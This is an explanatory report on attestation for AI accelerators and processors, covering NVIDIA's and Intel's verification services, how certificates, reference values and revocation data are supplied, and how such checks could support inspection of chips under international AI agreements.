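# Centralized vendor attestation services and locally verifiable attestation for AI chips

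## What does a chip attestation prove, and what does the chipmaker supply?

Attestation is a signed statement that a chip produces about its own identity, firmware and settings, for someone elsewhere to check. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its internal controllers. A company that rents computing power can use attestation to check that a remote processor is genuine and correctly configured before sending it confidential data. Under some proposals for governing AI, a government would use attestation to check the AI accelerators (the specialised processors that train and run large AI models) in somebody else's data centre.

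A signed statement from an unknown chip proves little on its own. The verifier also needs to know which signing keys belong to real chips and what correct firmware looks like, and the chipmaker usually supplies that information. The chipmaker can run an online attestation service that receives the chip's statement, checks it and returns a verdict. Or it can publish certificates and other data that anyone can store and use to check the statement on their own machine, which is called locally verifiable attestation. Intel ran an online service for its processors and later replaced it with certificates that anyone can check. NVIDIA supports both designs, though its local check still contacts NVIDIA's servers. The choice is probably an engineering detail for most cloud customers, but it matters much more when the verifier distrusts the chipmaker or the government the chipmaker answers to.

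### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, provides the standard vocabulary for the parties to an attestation. The attester is the device being checked, and it produces evidence, which consists of signed measurements of itself. The endorser vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign reliably, typically by issuing a certificate. The reference-value provider supplies the measurements that correct firmware should produce. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on that result, for instance by releasing a decryption key. Collateral here means everything the verifier needs besides the evidence.

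One organisation can hold several roles. The manufacturer is typically both endorser and reference-value provider. The verifier and the relying party can also share a machine, as they usually do in local checking, and then they need no protocol between them.

### Keys, measurements and freshness

Evidence depends on digital signatures. A chip holds a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to compute a signature over a message. Anyone can then use the matching public key, which need not be secret, to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Changing one character of the message makes the check fail.

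This leaves open who the holder is. A certificate identifies the holder through a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The issuer's key needs its own certificate, and the chain continues up to a root certificate, which the chipmaker signs with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. No higher certificate vouches for the root, so the verifier has to obtain it by a reliable route and store it safely. From then on, the verifier accepts every chip whose chain ends at that root as genuine.

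The measurements are hashes, which are short fingerprints of data computed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. In measured boot, the first code to run is stored in read-only memory. Before it starts the next program, it computes that program's hash and stores the hash where the program cannot alter it. Each later program does the same for whatever it starts. Nothing measures the first code, so the verifier has to rely on the chipmaker's endorsement of it.

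Measured boot differs from secure boot, in which a chip refuses to run firmware without the chipmaker's signature. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that firmware that passes secure boot may still have vulnerabilities, or NVIDIA may have revoked it since signing it. An old version with a known vulnerability still carries a valid signature. Attestation lets the verifier see which version is running and reject an unsafe one.

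Evidence can also be stale. Someone could record a good report today and present it next month, after loading different firmware. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the data it signs. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier chose the number, but Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may have generated the measurements long before it signed them, for example at boot.

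Chipmakers also need a way to withdraw a certificate when a key leaks or a device proves faulty. One way is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of withdrawn certificates. The verifier downloads the whole list and can then look up any chip without telling anyone. *RFC 6960* (Santesson et al., 2013) specifies the alternative, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the verifier asks a server about one certificate's current status and gets a signed answer.

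The live query returns more current information, but it also shows the server's operator what is being checked and from where. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, shut down its service for such queries, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its height. Each request disclosed which site somebody at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep that information, but Aas warns that an issuer could retain it by accident or be legally compelled to collect it. In the same way, a query about a chip's certificate discloses which chip is being checked, from which address and when. A CRL avoids this disclosure and works offline, but a verifier using last month's list will still accept a key revoked this morning.

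### One attestation from nonce to result

NVIDIA's H100 data-centre accelerator is a useful example because Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed its attestation procedure in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They intercepted the software that carries out the procedure and extracted the reports and certificates.

The chip prepares its signing key before the verifier generates a nonce for the session. The factory burned a unique secret into the silicon, and at start-up the chip combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a pair of attestation keys. If the firmware measured at start-up has been altered, the chip should therefore derive a different key, which the old certificate does not cover.

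The verifier then collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its permanent identity key, and NVIDIA's driver supplies those for the provisioning authority, the chip model and the root. The verifier replaces the supplied root with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise present forged certificates under a forged root and every signature would check out. It then checks the signatures up the chain and queries NVIDIA's OCSP server for the certificates' revocation status.

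If the certificate chain is valid, the verifier requests the attestation report and checks its signature with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier then fetches NVIDIA's signed files of reference values for those two versions, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes the public server that distributes RIMs for GPUs, network cards and switches. The RIMs have their own certificate chain, which the verifier checks against a second stored root.

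The verifier then compares each measurement in the report with the allowed values from the RIMs. If any measurement doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. The output can be a plain pass or fail, or a longer list. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, for example, lists an overall true-or-false result, the nonce, and separate entries for matters such as certificate expiry and OCSP status. If the GPU passes, the user can switch it into its ready state and send it work.

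Most attestation schemes rely on the same few tests. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists them for processors: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement matches a manifest that the relying party trusts, and the nonce is fresh.

### The chipmaker's four roles

Almost every step of the H100 procedure used something NVIDIA had made. This section treats revocation as a separate role, although RFC 9334 does not, because the chipmaker's power over it is distinct.

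| Role of the chipmaker | What it supplies | Nearest role in RFC 9334 | Remains when checking is local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key issuer | Certificates stating that given keys belong to genuine chips | Endorser | Yes |
| Reference-value publisher | Signed measurements of correct firmware | Reference-value provider | Yes |
| Revocation authority | CRLs or OCSP answers | None; whoever checks certificates must also check revocation | Yes |
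| Appraiser | The pass or fail itself | Verifier | No |

The key issuer's role starts in the factory with key provisioning, for which Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two methods. The manufacturer can generate the private key outside the chip and copy it in, but then the key's secrecy depends on how well the factory guarded it. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key pair internally and release only the public key. This is better, but the manufacturer must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from the chip, because an attacker who substitutes a different key obtains a valid endorsement for it.

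NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview* assigns the other three roles to three cloud services: one hosts the RIMs, one answers revocation queries, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service appraises evidence and returns a signed result. A customer can replace the Remote Attestation Service with a local verifier that performs the comparison, but NVIDIA still decides which keys are genuine, which measurements are acceptable and which certificates are still valid.

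A relying party still gains something by appraising the evidence itself. An online appraiser sees the evidence and can return a wrong result. It can also be unreachable, which RFC 9334 counts as a way for attestation to fail even when nothing is wrong with the device. Using an online appraiser is simpler, though, because a relying party that accepts signed results needs to trust only one organisation directly and never has to interpret a vendor's format.

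RFC 9334 also allows a verifier to store the keys of individual devices instead of continuing to rely on the endorser, after checking with the endorser once or analysing the device itself. The verifier then trusts only those devices, rather than every device the manufacturer has certified or will certify.

### What a pass leaves open

NVIDIA presents GPU attestation as cryptographic proof that hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Taken literally, this claim covers the machine but not the work it does. An H100 training a prohibited model and one forecasting the weather can run the same firmware with the same settings, and their reports would then match the same reference values. Software designers can extend measurement to the program itself. Bicakci's proposal does this for a language model that helps score grant applications, recording which model and scoring rubric were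 used on each document. But he stresses that attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision.

An attestation also doesn't prove where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on confidential virtual machines, treats the physical environment of an attested machine as an unverified assumption. It describes relay attacks, in which a machine forwards the challenge to a genuine one elsewhere and passes back a valid answer. Its remedy ties the evidence to the measured boot of the data centre's own hardware, which helps a customer who trusts the data centre's operator but does much less for one who suspects the operator.

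Response time also limits how far away a chip can be. The maximum distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the responder is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this bound to rented GPUs and observes that a dishonest host can add delay but cannot remove it, so it can only make a chip seem farther away. The method also needs proof that the intended chip replied, which the paper gets from a physical fingerprint of the silicon.

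A pass also does not rule out a backdoor, because a match with reference values shows only that the firmware is what NVIDIA published, and the published firmware could itself contain one. Outsiders have limited means of checking. Gu and colleagues describe the functions of the H100's security engines as largely undocumented. They could not establish which of two engines produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents disagree. When they scanned the control registers visible to the host computer in confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads returned non-zero values, and no public documentation explains what each register does. These gaps in documentation are not evidence of a backdoor, but they limit an outside examiner's ability to rule one out.

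Relying on a passing result also means assuming that the private key has not been extracted from the chip. NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe its internals. That is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a rogue administrator, but less so when the chips' owner is a state with a good laboratory.

### Ten thousand accelerators in another state

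Suppose two states have an agreement on AI, and one state's inspectorate must check 10,000 accelerators in a data centre in the other, the host state. The inspectorate wants to know whether the declared chips are present, genuine and running approved firmware. The chipmaker is based in one of the two states.

Some of this needs no cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that on-site inspectors read each chip's unique identifier and count the chips. But visits are occasional and intrusive, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the inspected party needs assurance that the inspectors pose no threat. Attestation could cover the time between visits. Certificates show that a chip is genuine but not that it is one of the 10,000 declared chips, so the inspectorate would also need a list of those chips' identities.

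The host has the most to fear from a chipmaker based in the inspectorate's state. If each of 10,000 chips triggered one OCSP query per day, the chipmaker would receive 10,000 timed queries a day about a sensitive facility. An online appraiser would also see firmware versions, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing which firmware is weak helps an attacker choose a target. The host may also fear that the chipmaker's government will order it to revoke valid certificates, making compliant chips fail and the host appear to be cheating, or that the approved firmware contains a backdoor. Checking locally with stored collateral removes the query traffic, but not the risk of forced revocation or a backdoor.

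If the chipmaker is based in the host's state, it is the inspectorate that has reason to distrust it. The chipmaker could certify keys that are not in any accelerator, so that a few servers could produce attestations for thousands of chips while the real chips run at an undeclared site. It could also publish reference values for firmware that misreports its settings, or leave a leaked key off the revocation list. Checking locally protects the inspectorate from a false verdict by the chipmaker's server, but a certificate for a false key would still pass a local check.

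## Why did Intel replace its attestation service with certificates that anyone can check?

Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of many Intel processors, lets a program run part of its code in an enclave, a protected region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Intel calls the evidence about an enclave and its processor a quote. At first, only the Intel Attestation Service (IAS), which Intel hosted, could check a quote. In 2018 Intel began publishing tools and signed data for checking quotes without IAS, and it shut IAS down on 2 April 2025.

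A quote starts the same way in both designs, as Intel described in a white paper. A remote party challenges an application, and the application's enclave produces a report that only another enclave on the same processor can check. Intel's quoting enclave checks this report and signs it with a key that outsiders can recognise. The designs differ in the kind of key and in who can check the signature.

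### Checking a quote through Intel's service

A company that wanted to check quotes had to register with Intel as a service provider. Under Intel's specification for IAS, the company signed in with an Intel account and received an identifier and a secret subscription key. Intel rejected requests without a recognised key. Registered companies could use a test environment freely, but they needed Intel's approval for the production environment. Intel also required a commercial licence for any SGX application that used the service in production.

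IAS relied on Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme in which each processor had its own key, but a verifier could tell only that some member of a large group had signed. Before asking for a quote, the service provider obtained the group's signature revocation list from Intel and passed it to the remote machine. This list identifies misused keys by signatures they have made. The quoting enclave then signed a quote containing the service provider's identifier, the measurement of the enclave being attested, and the security versions of the processor and the quoting enclave.

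The service provider sent the quote to Intel and could include a nonce of up to 32 characters. Intel checked the signature and looked for the signer in three revocation lists, which covered whole groups, individual private keys, and keys known only by their signatures. It also checked whether the platform's security versions were current.

Intel then returned one of ten results. Some were conclusive, such as an invalid signature or a revoked key. But for a genuine processor with outdated firmware, Intel reported the problem, listed the relevant security advisories and left the service provider to decide whether to trust the machine. Intel also did not assess the program in the enclave, so the service provider had to compare the enclave's measurement with the one it expected.

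Intel signed the whole response, which repeated the quote's body and the nonce and added a timestamp. The service provider checked the signature with a certificate it had downloaded after registering.

### Why nobody else could do the checking

The signature in an EPID quote was encrypted, and only Intel's service could decrypt it, so a service provider could read the measurements in a quote but could not check whether a genuine processor had signed them. Anyone with a group's public key can normally check a group signature, but the encryption and Intel's control of the revocation data made Intel the only possible verifier. Service providers could download the signature revocation list through the interface, but not the other two revocation lists.

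A service provider could keep Intel's signed report and show it to someone else, who could confirm that Intel had issued it, but neither of them could confirm that the report was correct.

Intel's service also had to be available each time someone checked an attestation. Intel limited how many requests each account could make in a given period, and the service could return an error when it was overloaded or under maintenance.

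### Intel's reasons for the change

In *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), Intel wrote that few services had existed for general-purpose attestation with the TPM (Trusted Platform Module, a security component in many computers). It built IAS around EPID partly to protect users' privacy. This protection suited personal computers, whose owners may not want every online service to recognise the same processor. It suited data centres less well, because operators already know their own servers and may want to know exactly which one signed a quote.

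By 2018, large enterprises and service providers had told Intel that they wanted to build their own attestation capabilities. Four reasons appear in Intel's *Orientation Guide*, published in 2019:

- Some organisations run large parts of their networks where internet services are out of reach.
- Some are reluctant to let a third party make trust decisions for them.
- Peer-to-peer applications benefit from not having a single point of verification.
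- Some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy properties.

These are Intel's own explanations to its customers, but Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer (2020), who were outside researchers, described similar benefits in *Formal Foundations for Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives*. They wrote that the new design improved performance and addressed concerns about availability. Of Intel's four reasons, only the reluctance to outsource trust decisions comes close to distrust of the verifier, and Intel did not suggest that anyone suspected it of giving false results. Its customers probably worried more about outages and loss of control. Under the new design, Intel no longer took part in each check, but it did not present this as protection against its own dishonesty.

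Intel then dropped EPID from its third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors, code-named Ice Lake, and from all later processors in that line. Intel said data-centre customers had moved to the newer attestation method because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. Consumer processors with SGX and the smaller Xeon E server range still supported EPID, according to an Intel page last reviewed in October 2022.

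### The keys and files in DCAP

Intel called the replacement Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP) because it supplied parts that customers could use to build their own attestation service. DCAP requires a processor feature called Flexible Launch Control, which lets the platform's owner, rather than Intel, decide which enclaves may run and which of those may read the processor's permanent identifier.

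In DCAP, the quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, according to an Intel developer guide. It is an ordinary key for ECDSA, a widely used signature standard, and the quote's signature is not encrypted. An outsider has no reason to trust a key that an enclave has just made, so another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, certifies it. The quoting enclave produces a report containing the hash of its new public key, and the provisioning certification enclave signs that report with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).

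The PCK belongs to one processor, or to one server if several processors work together as a single platform. It also depends on the platform's security versions, so a security update can give the platform a new PCK that needs its own certificate. The processor derives the PCK from a factory secret that Intel also holds, according to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a secure-computing product.

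According to Intel (2020), a PCK certificate contains the public key, the platform's permanent identifier, a code for its model, 16 component security version numbers, and a version number for the provisioning certification enclave. Intel's Processor CA (certificate authority) signs the certificates for single-processor machines, and its Platform CA signs those for multi-processor machines. Intel's SGX root certifies both of these intermediate authorities.

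Intel publishes its judgement of a platform's firmware in a separate signed file called TCB Info. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware and software on which the system's security depends. For each processor model, the file lists combinations of version numbers and gives each combination a status, such as up to date, out of date or revoked. Another signed file, QE Identity, describes Intel's quoting enclave by its signer, product number, settings and version.

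Intel distributes all these files through its Provisioning Certification Service (PCS). To get a PCK certificate, an operator runs a tool that collects the platform's encrypted identifier and version numbers, then sends them to Intel with an access key. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* explains that only these requests require a key, so anyone can download the revocation lists, TCB Info and QE Identity.

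### A full check, file by file

Besides the quote, a verifier needs eight files, all signed by Intel. The certificate lifetimes come from Intel's 2020 specification. The lifetimes of TCB Info and QE Identity come from examples in Intel's PCS documentation that run from 13 April to 13 May 2022.

| File | What the verifier learns from it | Who signed it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Intel's top public key | Intel's root, for itself | 31 December 2049 |
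| Intermediate certificate (Processor CA or Platform CA) | Which authority may issue PCK certificates | Intel's root | After about 15 years |
| PCK certificate | The platform's key, model and security versions | The intermediate authority | After about 7 years |
| TCB signing certificate | Which key signs TCB Info and QE Identity | Intel's root | After about 7 years |
| Root revocation list | Whether Intel has withdrawn a certificate that the root issued | Intel's root | On the next-update date in the list |
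| PCK revocation list | Whether Intel has withdrawn the platform's certificate | The intermediate authority | On the next-update date in the list |
| TCB Info | Which security versions are acceptable | The TCB signing key | After 30 days in Intel's example |
| QE Identity | What a genuine quoting enclave looks like | The TCB signing key | After 30 days in Intel's example |

The verifier starts from a copy of Intel's root public key that it already trusts. Intel built this key into its own verification library, according to the release notes (Intel, 2025). The verifier checks the root's signature on the intermediate certificate, then the intermediate authority's signature on the PCK certificate. It also checks the dates and looks for both certificates in the revocation lists.

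The verifier can then use the PCK certificate to check the signature on the quoting enclave's report. A valid signature shows that a genuine platform signed the report. The verifier hashes the attestation key supplied with the quote and confirms that the result matches the hash in the report. It also compares the quoting enclave's signer, product number, settings and version with QE Identity. Without that comparison, a different enclave could supply its own key and be mistaken for Intel's. Finally, the verifier uses the attestation key to check the signature on the quote itself.

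The verifier still has to check whether the platform's firmware is current. It reads the model code from the PCK certificate and takes the TCB Info file for that model, which lists security levels in order. It goes down the list to the first level at which the platform's 16 component numbers and the version number of its provisioning certification enclave all equal or exceed the listed values. The platform gets that level's status.

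Intel's example file for one processor model has two levels with the same component numbers but different minimum versions of the provisioning certification enclave, 11 for the up-to-date level and 5 for the out-of-date one. A platform with those component numbers and version 8 of the enclave meets only the second level, so it is out of date. With version 4 it would meet neither, and Intel's procedure would classify it as unsupported.

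Finally, the relying party compares the enclave's measurement with the one it expects and confirms that the quote covers its nonce, as it had to do under IAS. Intel's library can perform the platform checks inside an enclave or as ordinary software. The same files also serve Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects whole virtual machines. For TDX, the verifier compares additional version numbers, including those of the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines.

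### Stored files and old files

Many cloud companies and data centres block their servers from contacting the internet directly, so Intel supplies the code for a caching server, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS). It runs on the operator's own network and stores the PCK certificates, revocation lists, TCB Info and enclave identities. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes three ways to fill the cache. In lazy mode, the server contacts Intel whenever a client requests a file that is not in the cache. In request mode, it fetches files when an operator registers a platform. In offline mode, it only queues the identities of new platforms, and an administrator has to load the files.

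The caching server normally returns a stored file without asking Intel whether a newer one exists. This speeds up checking, but the operator has to refresh the files in time. Researchers exposed the risk of outdated files in late 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. They obtained a genuine SGX attestation key and built a bot that used it to forge quotes. Intel updated its revocation lists in response and told verifiers to replace any list fetched before 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. It warned that the sample verification tool distributed with the bot contained an old list and would still accept the forgeries.

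Intel publishes TCB Info on two schedules, so refreshing the files doesn't always give the verifier Intel's strictest judgement. When Intel discloses a vulnerability, the early version usually reflects the new requirement on the same day. The standard version, which the PCS returns by default, usually follows 12 months later. During that year, two honest verifiers could reach different results from the same quote on the same day, because a platform without the fix can pass as up to date under the standard version and fail under the early one.

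Intel's PCCS documentation gives the delay for the standard version as about six weeks, while its PCS documentation indicates 12 months. An operator who relied on the six-week figure would expect the default data to be much stricter than the PCS documentation indicates. Intel numbers each set of data so that verifiers can agree on which one to use, but it stops supplying sets older than the current standard version. Anyone who wants to repeat an old check under the rules that applied at the time has to keep the files.

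### The closure on 2 April 2025

Intel closed IAS more than six years after it announced DCAP. In its *End of Life Announcement*, Intel gave the closing date and said that it had restricted the test environment on 29 September 2024. It later confirmed that the closure covered all versions of the service's interface. Intel gave commercial reasons for the closure, saying that many of the processors that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lives, that newer products supported only DCAP, and that it wanted to concentrate on those products.

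After IAS closed, software that still sent it quotes could not get a result, even if the processor was genuine and fully updated. Operators could move to DCAP only if their processors supported it, and Intel no longer ran a service that could check quotes from processors limited to EPID. Anyone who had saved an EPID quote without submitting it could no longer have it checked, because the signature was encrypted for Intel. Reports that Intel had already signed could still be checked, because confirming the signature requires only Intel's certificates.

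If Intel closed the PCS instead, the effects would be slower. Anyone with stored files could still check the signatures on existing quotes, but the TCB Info would soon expire, and the verifier would have to decide whether to accept it.

Intel recommended replacing IAS with either DCAP or Intel Trust Authority (now Intel Tiber Trust Authority), an attestation service that Intel hosts for customers who don't want to run their own verifier. In 2018, Intel had said it did not intend to build its own service on the DCAP tools. Like IAS, Trust Authority is an online verifier, so its users must be able to reach Intel and send it evidence.

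However, customers now have an alternative that they lacked under IAS. Intel states that SGX supports only ECDSA remote attestation, so a customer who doubts a hosted verifier's answer can check the same quote with DCAP. Customers can also choose another company's hosted verifier. For example, Phala's *Attestation API Reference* describes a cloud company's online service that checks SGX and TDX quotes. A customer who uses such a service still relies on Intel's certificates, but Intel does not decide the result.

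### What still depends on Intel

Intel uses the PCS for its remaining roles of issuing keys, publishing reference values and handling revocation. Even operators who never send Intel a quote need the PCS to supply new files in a format their software can read.

Intel's retirement of old versions of the PCS interface illustrates this dependence. Intel planned to shut down versions 2 and 3 by 31 October 2025. A moderator on Intel's customer forum, Scott_R_Intel, then announced in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* that the deadline had been extended to 30 April 2026, and urged users to move to version 4 as soon as possible. Some operators had to upgrade their own software to make the change. For example, the caching server in Intel's DCAP 1.9 release worked only with version 3.

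If an operator did not upgrade, its caching server could keep returning stored files after Intel switched off the old interface, but it could not fetch replacements. If its TCB Info lasted 30 days, as in Intel's example, the file would expire within a month. A verifier that enforces expiry dates would then stop accepting every platform that relied on the server, although the processors had not changed. A verifier that ignored the dates would keep working but miss new revocations and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

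Operators also have to go back to Intel after security updates, because a platform needs a certificate for the PCK that matches its new security versions. An operator can request certificates for all the security levels that Intel has already defined for a platform, but not for future levels. Intel's service rejects a request with an error if Intel considers the processor invalid or revoked, or if the security versions in the request are below the minimum that Intel supports. An operator that already holds the certificate for a platform's current versions can keep using it until it expires after about seven years, unless Intel revokes it.

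## Which steps in checking an NVIDIA GPU still depend on NVIDIA?

A customer can compare an NVIDIA GPU's measurements with reference values on its own machine, but by default NVIDIA's software contacts NVIDIA during the check to get the reference values and the status of the certificates. NVIDIA's current tools let customers store the reference values. Checking for revoked certificates locally is harder, because the tools accept only responses from an OCSP server and, by default, only fresh ones. By contrast, an Intel customer can check a quote with stored files, without contacting Intel that day.

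NVIDIA offers three ways to check a GPU's attestation evidence. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) appraises the evidence in NVIDIA's cloud. The local verifier is software that does this on a machine the customer controls. Trust Outpost is a server that customers install on their own network to hold copies of NVIDIA's data. The checks are much the same in all three.

### The checks behind one result

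Trust Authority, Intel's hosted verifier, can forward GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel's guide to attesting GPUs with it includes a sample result for a server with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, running driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35 (Intel, 2026). The sample lists the outcome of each check on each GPU separately, so a reader can see which checks use NVIDIA's data.

The check starts with a nonce, a 32-byte number. All the GPUs in the sample signed the same nonce, and a single request can cover up to eight GPUs. After checking the nonce, signature and certificate chain, the verifier compares the firmware identifiers in the certificate and the report. A mismatch would suggest that the certificate belongs to a different firmware state.

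In the sample, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. Intel's processor certificates expire after about seven years, so a leaked Intel key eventually stops working even if nobody notices the leak. A leaked GPU key would keep working until NVIDIA revoked it, so revocation data matters more for GPUs than for Intel processors.

The verifier finds the driver and VBIOS RIMs by version. A driver RIM's identifier, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, combines the chip's code name with the driver version. The example file in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* is an XML document containing the GPU model, driver version, a numbered list of hashes, NVIDIA's signature and four certificates. Each RIM covers only some of the measurements in the report. The verifier confirms that no measurement is active in both files, then compares the report with the combined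 list.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the RIM Service groups the measured items into hardware configuration, firmware, hardware state after start-up, settings that change while the GPU runs, microcode that the driver loads into the GPU, and "signed opaque data". NVIDIA describes the last group only as proprietary data structures, so a verifier can confirm that they match the reference values without knowing what they contain.

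Revocation checks cover the GPU's certificate chain and the chains that came with the two RIMs. For each chain, the sample shows whether the OCSP responses had valid signatures and matching nonces, and whether the certificates were in good standing. The H100's chain has five certificates and the chain in NVIDIA's example RIM has four. If the VBIOS RIM's chain also has four, and the verifier skips the three roots, it needs OCSP responses for ten certificates to check one GPU. It can reuse many of these responses for other GPUs of the same model in the same server.

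The sample also shows that secure boot was on and debugging was off, and it ends with a single true-or-false value covering all the GPUs. A customer does not have to accept that value as final. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to nvattest, its command-line attestation tool, explains how to add a policy file that, for example, rejects any GPU with debugging enabled.

### What the verifier needs

| Item | Who signs it | Where it comes from | Can the verifier store it? | What fails without it |
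|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Nobody | The verifier generates it | No, each check needs a new one | An old report could pass as current |
| Attestation report | The GPU, with its attestation key | The GPU, through NVIDIA's driver | Yes, but only as a record of that check | The verifier has nothing to check |
| GPU certificate chain | The issuer of each certificate, up to NVIDIA's root | The GPU and the driver | Yes | The verifier cannot tell whether the key belongs to a genuine GPU |
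| Root certificates for GPUs and for RIMs | NVIDIA | The verifier's own trusted copies | Yes | A forged chain could pass |
| Driver RIM and VBIOS RIM | NVIDIA | The RIM Service, a cache or a local folder | Yes, for as long as their certificates are valid | The verifier cannot say whether the measurements are acceptable |
| OCSP answers | NVIDIA's OCSP service | That service or a cache | Briefly, and only with the nonce check off | Under the default policy, the GPU fails |
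| CPU evidence | The processor | The protected virtual machine that uses the GPU | Yes, but only as a record of that check | The software controlling the GPU remains unchecked |
| CPU collateral | The processor's maker, such as Intel | The maker's certificate service or a cache | Yes | The verifier cannot check the CPU evidence |

The nonce is the only item on the list that the verifier can make for itself.

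### Sending the evidence to NRAS

With NRAS, the customer's software collects the report and certificates from the driver and sends them to NVIDIA. NRAS fetches the RIMs, checks the evidence and returns a signed token. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, NRAS runs in an attested enclave in the cloud and saves customers from building their own attestation infrastructure.

This is close to the design that Intel abandoned, and it can also fail when the service is slow or unreachable. Intel warns that if NRAS times out, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token, even if Intel's own check of the processor succeeded. If the delay is long enough, the nonce expires and the client has to start again. Intel recommends that customers write software that retries, and supply an NVIDIA API key (an access code tied to a customer's account), because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability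 without one and may limit the number of requests.

The feature request *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS* describes the same problem. The user who filed it with NVIDIA, a self-described newcomer to GPU computing, wrote that each new workload had to wait for an answer from NRAS before it could start, which slowed large deployments and made them depend on NVIDIA's service staying up. This is one user's account of one set-up, but it is consistent with Intel's warning.

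Users also depend on NVIDIA contractually. NVIDIA (2026) requires a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential-computing software and services, and allows free use only for development. Its service-level agreement applies to licensed customers, who must keep usage records that NVIDIA may audit.

### The local verifier's calls to NVIDIA

nvattest uses the local verifier by default, so a customer who runs the simplest command never contacts NRAS. The tool still contacts NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services unless the customer gives it other addresses. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the software compares the values locally and uses NVIDIA's cloud services for the rest.

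Intel says that its Trust Authority can run a copy of the local verifier instead of forwarding GPU evidence to NRAS, but that it still gets the RIMs and the certificates' status from NVIDIA. Intel then compares the evidence with the RIMs itself, so an NRAS outage would no longer block the result, but an outage of NVIDIA's OCSP service still could.

When a customer checks a GPU locally, NVIDIA no longer receives the GPU's report or decides the result. The customer can also keep the report and repeat the comparison later with different software.

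Who benefits from local verification depends on where the verifier runs. NVIDIA has customers run nvattest inside the virtual machine that uses the GPU. That suits a customer checking its own rented machine, but an outside relying party has little reason to believe a "pass" from the machine it is checking. It can instead choose the nonce itself and ask the remote machine only for evidence. One nvattest command collects the evidence for a given nonce and saves it to a file, and another can check that file on a different computer. The relying party then needs to trust its own computer and NVIDIA's collateral, but not the remote machine's verdict. This works better for an inspectorate checking a foreign data centre than either NRAS or a verifier on the host's machine.

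### Trust Outpost

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* promotes Trust Outpost as a complete on-premises solution for large deployments, organisations that must keep data within their own borders, and air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. NVIDIA's September 2026 terms define the product more narrowly, as software for deploying a cache of RIM and OCSP data.

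The narrower definition describes the trust relationship better. Trust Outpost changes where the verifier fetches NVIDIA's data, but NVIDIA still signs that data. The cache operator cannot forge a RIM or mark a revoked certificate as good, because it doesn't have NVIDIA's signing keys, but it can withhold a file or keep serving an old one. NVIDIA should no longer receive a request for every check, although the cache still has to contact NVIDIA for updates unless someone carries them in by hand.

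Outdated cached data matters most when one company runs the cache for others, as a cloud provider might for its tenants. NVIDIA therefore sets conditions for customers who cache its output while serving their own users. They may not present altered data as NVIDIA's or stop their users from going directly to NVIDIA. They must pass on revocations promptly, publish how often they refresh the cache, and state that NVIDIA may update its data more often than that.

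These conditions give tenants some protection against a careless cloud provider. But the provider makes these promises to NVIDIA, and if it breaks them, the tenant will see nothing wrong in the data itself, because an old OCSP response still carries a valid signature. The right to ask NVIDIA directly protects tenants more, but only if they trust NVIDIA and can reach it.

### Supported GPUs and the current SDK

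NVIDIA's attestation software development kit (SDK), on which nvattest runs, collects evidence from GPUs "starting in the Hopper generation", according to *Groups*, part of the SDK's documentation. Intel lists the Hopper H100 and H200 and the Blackwell B100 and B200 as supported in its client software, and says it and its customers have validated the H100 and B200. Red Hat (2026), a software company that integrates these features, wrote in May that NVIDIA's confidential computing covered Hopper and Blackwell and would extend to Rubin, the next generation.

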